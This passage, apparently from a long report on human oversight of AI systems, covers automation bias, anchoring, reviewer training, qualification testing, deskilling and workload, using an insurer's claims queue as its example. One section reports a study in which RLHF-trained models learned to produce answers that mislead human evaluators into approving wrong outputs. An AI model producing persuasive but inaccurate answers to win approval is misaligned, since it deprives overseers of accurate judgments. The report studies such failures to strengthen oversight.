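Newer studies mostly find that experience offers some protection against bad AI advice, but they are small. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and didn't change for very experienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review, found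 several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI help, though many had only one reader in an experience group. AI advice may well affect inexperienced people the most, whether it is good or bad.

### What training can change

Subject knowledge, knowledge of the system's typical errors and skill in applying the written rule are separate, and each needs its own training. For example, a plumber reviewing claims for an insurer could understand burst pipes well but not know that the insurer's system misreads dates, or how the insurer interprets "sudden" damage.

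Training in the subject has the longest record. McGaghie and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of 14 medical training studies found that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated attempts with feedback) taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites this result but cautions that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

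The most promising way to prepare reviewers for a system's errors is to let them experience some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Just telling people that automation can fail seems to do less. According to Gan and Gan, earlier research found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts.

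General lessons about AI don't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it. The course also covered language models in general, but reviewers need to know which mistakes the system they are reviewing makes.

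Worked examples are a good way to teach people to apply a rule. In frame-of-reference training, raters score sample cases, compare their scores with an agreed standard and discuss the differences. Roch and colleagues found in a 2012 meta-analysis that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation, which makes the average trained rater more accurate than roughly 69% of untrained raters. Most of that research concerned managers rating employees, but the insurer could use the same method to train people to judge "sudden" damage, using past claims that its senior staff have settled.

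Examples help less when there is no reliable rule to learn. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested three quick ways of training people to tell text by GPT-3, an early language model, from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance, and the best training raised accuracy only to 55%.

Few training studies retest people months later, but some effects last. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) taught people about common errors of judgment, such as anchoring on the first figure they see. A single session with a computer game that gave feedback reduced these biases by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months or more later. A video had a smaller effect, about 19% at both times. But Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis found that performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without practice, and that cognitive skills faded faster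 than physical ones. The insurer should therefore prefer short, repeated exercises with feedback to one long course.

### Who should grade AI models' answers

Developers and researchers also need reviewers to grade models' answers, and these graders range from anonymous crowd workers to professors. Crowd workers are good enough for judging what ordinary people understand or prefer, such as which of two replies is clearer. *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (Snow et al., 2008) found that, on average, it took four crowd workers' ratings of the emotion in a news headline to match one expert's, because averaging the ratings cancels out individual slips.

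Polling several reviewers can't supply knowledge that none of them has. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. People like these can't reliably grade answers to such questions, and polling more of them would probably not help much.

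Specialists are expensive, so some evaluators have them write the marking scheme instead of marking every answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model then checks each reply against the criteria. This works to the extent that the criteria cover what matters, and physicians still have to check a sample of the model's marking.

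Evaluators usually screen graders on sample tasks. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared applicants' judgments with the researchers' own, looking for about 75% agreement, and hired about 40 people. Graders in a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% in the screened group. Screening for agreement with the employer doesn't necessarily produce more consistent graders, and it can select people who share the employer's blind spots. It is better to test applicants on answers known to be right or wrong, if such answers exist.

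Evaluators also need to know whether graders are doing the work themselves, because a grader who uses a language model gives them a second model's opinion when they have paid for a person's. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model.

### When the model outperforms the reviewers

Sometimes no available reviewer is as good as the model. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians scored a median of 74% on difficult diagnostic cases with conventional resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *HealthBench*, physicians could improve on answers from 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. Under the referral rule, asking such reviewers for an overall verdict reduces accuracy and costs money.

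Training models on the approval of weaker reviewers makes those reviewers more likely to approve bad answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that people would rate highly. The models became more convincing but not more accurate. Among evaluators with a few minutes per answer, the rate of approving bad answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

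The best remedy is to give reviewers a narrower question that they can still answer. A claims reviewer who is worse than the system at assessing fire damage can still check whether the invoice it relied on exists. A programmer can run tests on code that is too long to read closely. Other models can also help by pointing out what to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people working with an AI critic wrote more complete code reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. However, they could see which quotations from the story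 were genuine, and many real disputes have no evidence that is so easy to verify.

### A qualification test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of showing that oversight works. A checklist records whether reviewers have been trained and warned about automation bias. An empirical test measures whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues accept that tests cost far more and that results from one setting may not apply to another. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. An afternoon's test is a small expense for a reviewer who will decide thousands of claims.

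The insurer could build its test from past claims for which at least two senior adjusters have agreed on the right answer from the primary evidence. The AI's recommendation would be right for some claims and wrong for others, and candidates wouldn't know how many were wrong. The wrong recommendations should include the system's known faults, such as misread dates, and cover both false alarms and missed problems. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. Median detection of those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and a test that included only false alarms wouldn't reveal this weakness.

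Candidates need separate pass marks for catching errors and for leaving right outputs alone, because a single score can conceal a serious fault. In the insurer's low band, 70% of recommendations are right, so different habits would lead to these results:

| Candidate | Errors caught | Right outputs left alone | Accuracy on low-band claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 70% |
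| Rarely disagrees | 20% | 100% | 76% |
| Suspects everything | 95% | 80% | 84.5% |
| Meets both pass marks | 85% | 95% | 92% |

Pass marks of 85% and 95% produce the 92% accuracy that the insurer assumes. The candidate who rarely disagrees with the system is only accurate enough for a $12 review to break even. The suspicious candidate would pass a test with an overall pass mark of 80%, but would overturn a fifth of the system's correct decisions. If wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one, the insurer can also set a higher pass mark for catching wrong refusals.

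Part of the test should hide the system's recommendation, to measure unaided skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it. The insurer should use different claims for the aided and unaided parts, because reusing the same ones can make AI seem to help weaker reviewers more than it does. When Yu and colleagues used the same X-rays to measure both radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. The pattern disappeared with separate X-rays, because it came from bad luck on the first measurement that didn't repeat on the second. For the same reason, an insurer that retrains its lowest scorers will see some improvement even if the training is useless.

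A passing score also goes out of date. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest and whether a system update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. The insurer could reasonably test reviewers every year and give a shorter test after a major model update, a new product or a long absence. Reviewers probably try harder in a test than in their daily work, so the insurer will also need to include seeded cases in that work.

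### Whether AI use erodes unaided skill

A reviewer who passes the first test may get worse because of the AI. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. According to Sánchez's summary, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Members of the research team told The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

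Critics have offered several other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that veterans could lose a skill in three months and suggested they may only have changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly.

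The drop was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, since unusually high results are usually followed by lower ones, though the researchers found it surprising. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines an algorithm's effect on skill as the difference between people's unaided decisions after using the algorithm and the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. Estimating this effect requires a comparison group without the algorithm. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because workload, patients and experience change over time anyway.

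A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
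| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. This trial had no comparison group either, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI, which may mean they hardly relied on it and had little to lose.

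Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. But an insurer's reviewers who use the system every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, so it could still affect them.

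Outside medicine, researchers can randomise who gets AI, which makes the results easier to interpret, though their experiments cover short periods and simpler skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning. On the final problems, those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often than the others. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Both experiments tested people who were still learning or practising, so they raise more concern about trainee reviewers than about experienced ones.

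### Practice without the AI

The usual proposal is to schedule regular work with the AI switched off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that moving effort from one task to another is unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, calls for basic competence in standard procedures before doctors adopt AI and continuous monitoring afterwards.

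Neither the letter nor the Polish researchers' reply cites a trial showing that AI-off sessions preserve a reviewer's skill. The best support comes from a study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, which found that recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Regulators already set minimums for recent practice. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days, and reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter and pass an annual operating test.

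Without such a minimum, an organisation has less reason to pay for practice when its system is good. Gan and Gan modelled this choice mathematically. In one example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors that people and checker catch together from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then drops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with the 75% they would have caught had it kept the weaker checker. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how an organisation trying to limit costs could end up unprepared without anyone being careless.

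The insurer's reviewers can practise with little extra work because they already read 1,000 claims a week. Each reviewer could decide ten of these without seeing the system's recommendation, and the results would also show over time how well reviewers judge claims unaided. Trainees should also get some easy claims to learn from, since the system would otherwise settle them.

The insurer also has to start training reviewers before a failure happens. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve needed when new training takes four periods to become effective and 10% of existing capability is lost in each period. Capability shrinks three times before the new training takes effect, so the organisation has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ (about 1.37) times the capability it needs. If the insurer needs the equivalent of ten fully skilled reviewers to keep working through an outage, it should have about fourteen when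 the outage begins.

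## Presenting a case without biasing the reviewer

Reviewers who have passed a qualification test can still make avoidable mistakes because of what the screen shows them and in what order. The main risk comes from seeing the AI system's own answer, which can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output. A reviewer who has seen the system fail too often may also reject a correct one.

### Automation bias

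Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking the other evidence, or even though that evidence contradicts it.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment on both. Eighty students flew a simulated plane. Half of them had an automated aid that told them about events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

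The aid failed to report 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid made recommendations that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong recommendations on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Too much faith in the aid can't fully explain this, because the students thought its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A common explanation is that people stop checking the gauges because checking takes effort and usually confirms what the aid reported. Skitka also considered that people may see the gauge but give it less weight than the aid. An insurer could deal with the first problem by making reviewers open the invoice before they decide, but that wouldn't help reviewers who read the invoice and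 then trust the system over it.

Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for students without it. An organisation that looks only at overall accuracy could miss the problem. The aid failed on only 12 events in 100, whereas the insurer's system is wrong on 30% of low-band claims, so a reviewer gains much less by following it on those claims.

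### Anchoring on the first answer

Even a reviewer who distrusts the system can be influenced by its answer. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

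People who are shown a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, which Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. If an insurer's system suggests $600 for a laptop, a reviewer who would otherwise have settled on $900 might move only to $750.

People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 was 512, and for the same numbers in descending order it was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

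Experts anchor on AI outputs too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology practitioners moved their estimates towards an AI system's prediction whether or not the system was accurate, and gave the prediction nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that anchoring on AI gets stronger when people have little time.

### Rejecting good advice

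Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting right advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which a definition cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A design that makes reviewers more suspicious does not by itself give them that ability.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people reject algorithms. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts.

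Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver might excuse their own choice of a slow route but stop trusting a satnav for the same error.

A referral queue could easily produce this reaction. The insurer's reviewers see the low band, where the system is wrong on 30% of claims, but not the high band, where it is wrong on 1%. Some distrust is reasonable on the claims they see, but a reviewer who concludes that the system is useless will overturn many of its correct outputs. Telling reviewers how accurate the system is in each band may help.

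Specialists can also disregard correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors involved a subtype that is hard to recognise, and they kept making these errors even though the AI's output indicated the right diagnosis. However, the AI made readings faster and more consistent.

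### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations (Hedges' g), so that different tasks are comparable:

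| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the organisation would have done better using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger for tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), which is what most reviewers do. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though that could be due to chance.

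In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

By this reasoning, the insurer might gain from showing reviewers the system's output in the low band, where they are more accurate than the system. But the averages are a weak guide to any one workplace, because the effects varied widely between experiments and most of the variation remains unexplained. The experiments also compared people and AI over whole sets of cases, whereas the insurer's low band contains only the cases on which the system is unsure. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse when they saw an uncertain prediction.

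### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

People may treat the same advice differently depending on where they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair score was easy to work out. In one version the fair score was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and in the other it was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient.

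When the suggested score was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair score by an average of 1.58 points if the suggestion came from an AI and 1.38 if it came from a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference rose to 0.3 points, or 22% of the average miss with a colleague's suggestion. When the suggested score was too lenient, the average miss was 1.81 points with an AI's suggestion and 1.93 with a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

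The reason for the extra deference isn't clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more able than a harsh colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able in both versions. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though some of these group differences could be due to chance. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that its most technically minded staff will be its most critical reviewers.

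A wrongly refused claim is like an overly harsh score. If claims reviewers behave like the teachers, they will let more wrong refusals stand when an AI made them than when a colleague did, and customers will bear the cost. Hiding the source of the recommendation would remove only the extra deference to the AI, because the teachers' marks were also far off when the score came from a colleague, even with the checklist in front of them.

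### Reviewers' own prejudice

Reviewers' own preferences can affect which AI outputs they override, so human review may not catch discrimination as reliably as organisations often expect. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

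Each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Working alone, they favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair AI, their preference for women disappeared, but their bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

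Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Some of their overrides favoured the kind of applicant they had said they preferred. These prejudices influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

Other studies have found that people respond to the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had online participants predict criminal defendants' behaviour with a risk score. Using the score raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that Dutch participants were more likely to follow advice that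 matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't find this among civil servants, tested shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found the same pattern in real bail decisions, where Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

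Hiding a customer's name and nationality from reviewers would help where these don't matter to the claim, but they often appear in the original documents. The insurer also needs to compare how often reviewers overturn correct outputs and accept incorrect ones for different groups of customers. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals interviewed after the experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The paper recommends providing this guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

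### What showing the output could cost the insurer

The 92% figure for the insurer's reviewers assumes they decide independently. Suppose when they see the system's recommendation, they catch 60% of the 300 errors in the low band and wrongly overturn 5% of the 700 correct outputs. They would miss 120 errors and add 35, leaving 155 errors.

| Review of the 1,000 low-band claims | Errors left | Weekly cost, including reviews |
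|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $60,000 |
| Reviewers see the output | 155 | $43,000 |
| Reviewers decide independently | 80 | $28,000 |

Showing the output would cost the insurer $15,000 a week, or $15 a claim. Reviewer time costs $12 per 10 minutes, so hiding the output would save money even if it made each review 12 minutes longer.

The 60% is an assumption, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, because people who were better than the AI usually gained from seeing its output. If reviewers still overturned 5% of correct outputs, they would have to catch more than 85% of the errors to beat independent review. If seeing the output also led them to overturn only 2% of correct outputs, for example, they would have to catch more than 78% of the errors.

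The insurer could test which is true of its own staff by hiding the output on a random half of one week's low-band claims, showing it on the other half, and having senior adjusters determine the right answers. A difference as large as the one in the table would mean about 78 errors in one half and 40 in the other, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Judging before seeing the output

A popular compromise is to have reviewers record their own decision first, then see the AI output and revise their decision if they wish. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designs that interrupt quick judgments and make people think. The evidence for it is mixed.

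Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. These are the shares of answers that named the right ingredient:

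| Design | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, down from 72%). People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

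Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The others listened and answered before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten sounds, 60% on the next ten, then 50%, and finally zero.

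As the AI became less accurate, the physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, the physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, and the others were right 65% of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so they didn't show that judging first works better than a short delay. In both studies, people who had seen a wrong AI answer did worse than people without AI, even if they had thought about the case first. The physicians' unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their final answers became less accurate because they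 changed right answers to wrong ones.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the AI. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, and when the AI made a mistake, it overlooked that ingredient. Someone who had already identified the ingredient, such as bread, could see that it was missing from the AI's list. A physician who heard a murmur and then read the AI's assessment of "normal" could check it only by replaying the recording.

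Someone who can't check the AI has to decide whom to trust, and that depends on how sure they feel. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 participants solving visual reasoning puzzles. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% if they had been most confident. As the heart-sound AI got worse, the physicians' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though their accuracy didn't fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to blame themselves for the disagreements.

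Chance may also have contributed to the 12.5-point gap on the last ten sounds. With only 24 physicians in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Still, the study gives no sign that judging first helped.

The insurer should treat the reviewer's first answer as the decision unless there is a specific reason to change it. Suppose reviewers are right on 92% of low-band claims, the system is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 332 of the 1,000 claims a week, and the reviewer will be right on 276 of those, or 83%. A reviewer who defers to the system whenever they disagree will therefore usually be wrong. In the other 56 disagreements, a second look could correct the reviewer's error, so the system's output is still worth revealing if reviewers change their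 answer only when they can point to something in the primary evidence.

### Hiding the output

The other option is never to show the reviewer the output, as the DWP does with its fraud ratings. This removes the anchor completely and requires no development work. However, the reviewer then gets no help from a system that may have detected something they missed, such as a duplicate invoice.

Hiding the output also doesn't stop reviewers from knowing that a claim was referred. If they know that the system had low confidence in every claim in their queue, they may assume that something is wrong with each one. Adding random claims to the queue, like the DWP's control cases, makes that assumption less reliable. The insurer can't solve the problem by hiding only the recommendation, because reviewers would still see the facts that the system extracted, and the error in the laptop claim was in one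 of those facts, the misread date.

### Showing confidence and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither of two common aids for reviewers, showing how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer, made a significant difference on average. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than showing an explanation alone.

A reviewer could use confidence to decide which outputs to distrust, but the referral rule has already used most of that information. If every claim in the queue has a confidence near 70%, the number doesn't help the reviewer find the 30% that are wrong. The number can also mislead the reviewer if the insurer shows the raw score, which was 85% for the laptop claim.

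Explanations can even increase over-reliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation and take the fact that there is one as a sign that the system is competent. The grades in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came with a breakdown by characteristic, so anyone using the generic AI could see that it marked women down for being women, yet they were still as likely to follow it.

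*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check whether the answer is right. "Similar to previously refused claims" doesn't let a reviewer do that, but "The invoice is dated 11 March" does if it comes with a link to the date on the invoice, which the reviewer can follow in a few seconds.

### Primary evidence first, then the case against

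If reviewers see AI-written material at all, they should probably see the original first. *First Impressions* (2026) studied how AI summaries of user reviews affect people's opinions. The summaries had the most influence when people read them before the reviews, especially if the summaries were negative. When people read the reviews first, adding the summary often changed nothing. The study didn't test professional decisions, but its finding is a reason to worry about processes like Allianz's Project Nemo, in which a person decides on a claim using an AI agent's summary.

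Reviewers who see the primary evidence first can misread it and then anchor on their own first impression, even when the summary is right. Asking them for evidence against an answer may help, whether they are anchored on the summary or on that impression. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price that was either too high or too low. The suggestion had less influence on experts who were first asked why it might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues mention ruling out an alternative as another way to make people think, but did not test it with AI advice. Such a question is easy to add, but reviewers who face it on every claim may start giving stock answers, so it makes more sense to ask it only when the reviewer and the system disagree.

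For the laptop claim, the insurer's screen would first show the photograph, the invoice and the customer's statement. The reviewer would enter the invoice date, which they read as 17 March, and a decision to pay. The screen would show only afterwards that the system had recommended refusal because it read the date as 11 March. It would display an enlarged image of the smudged digits and prompt the reviewer to consider what would show that 17 March is wrong. The reviewer would compare the digit with a clear 7 in the shop's phone number and keep the decision to pay.

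## Keeping the workload within reviewers' capacity

Reviewers need time to open the invoice first and reconsider each disagreement, and these steps are the easiest to skip when the queue is long. The insurer's 1,000 low-band referrals a week take 10 minutes each, or 167 hours in total. If a full-time reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviews after meetings, training and breaks, the insurer needs 5.6 reviewers. Referring the middle band too, where the system is right on 90% of claims, would take 500 hours and nearly 17 reviewers.

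Six reviewers can supply 180 hours a week, and the claims would take up 93% of that time. When one reviewer is away, the other five can review only 900 claims, so the backlog grows by 100 claims a week.

### Why queues grow sharply near full capacity

Queues form even when reviewers have enough time on average, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do at 10 a.m. can't save that time for a rush at 3 p.m. How quickly reviewers recover from a rush depends on their spare capacity. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has 12 spare minutes an hour, so a two-hour backlog takes ten hours to clear. At 95%, the reviewer has 3 spare minutes an hour, and the same backlog takes 40 hours.

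The simplest mathematical model has one reviewer, claims that arrive at random and review times that vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

With 10-minute reviews, the formula gives these waits:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
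| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |
| 99% | 990 minutes |

Claims wait much less when reviewers share one queue, because each claim goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, a claim would wait 18 minutes on average for one of the insurer's six reviewers. But 5% more referrals would triple that to about 55 minutes, and 8% more would take up all of the team's time, so the queue would keep growing. Real claims also arrive less evenly than the model assumes, since one storm can damage hundreds of homes on the same night.

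### Attention over a long session

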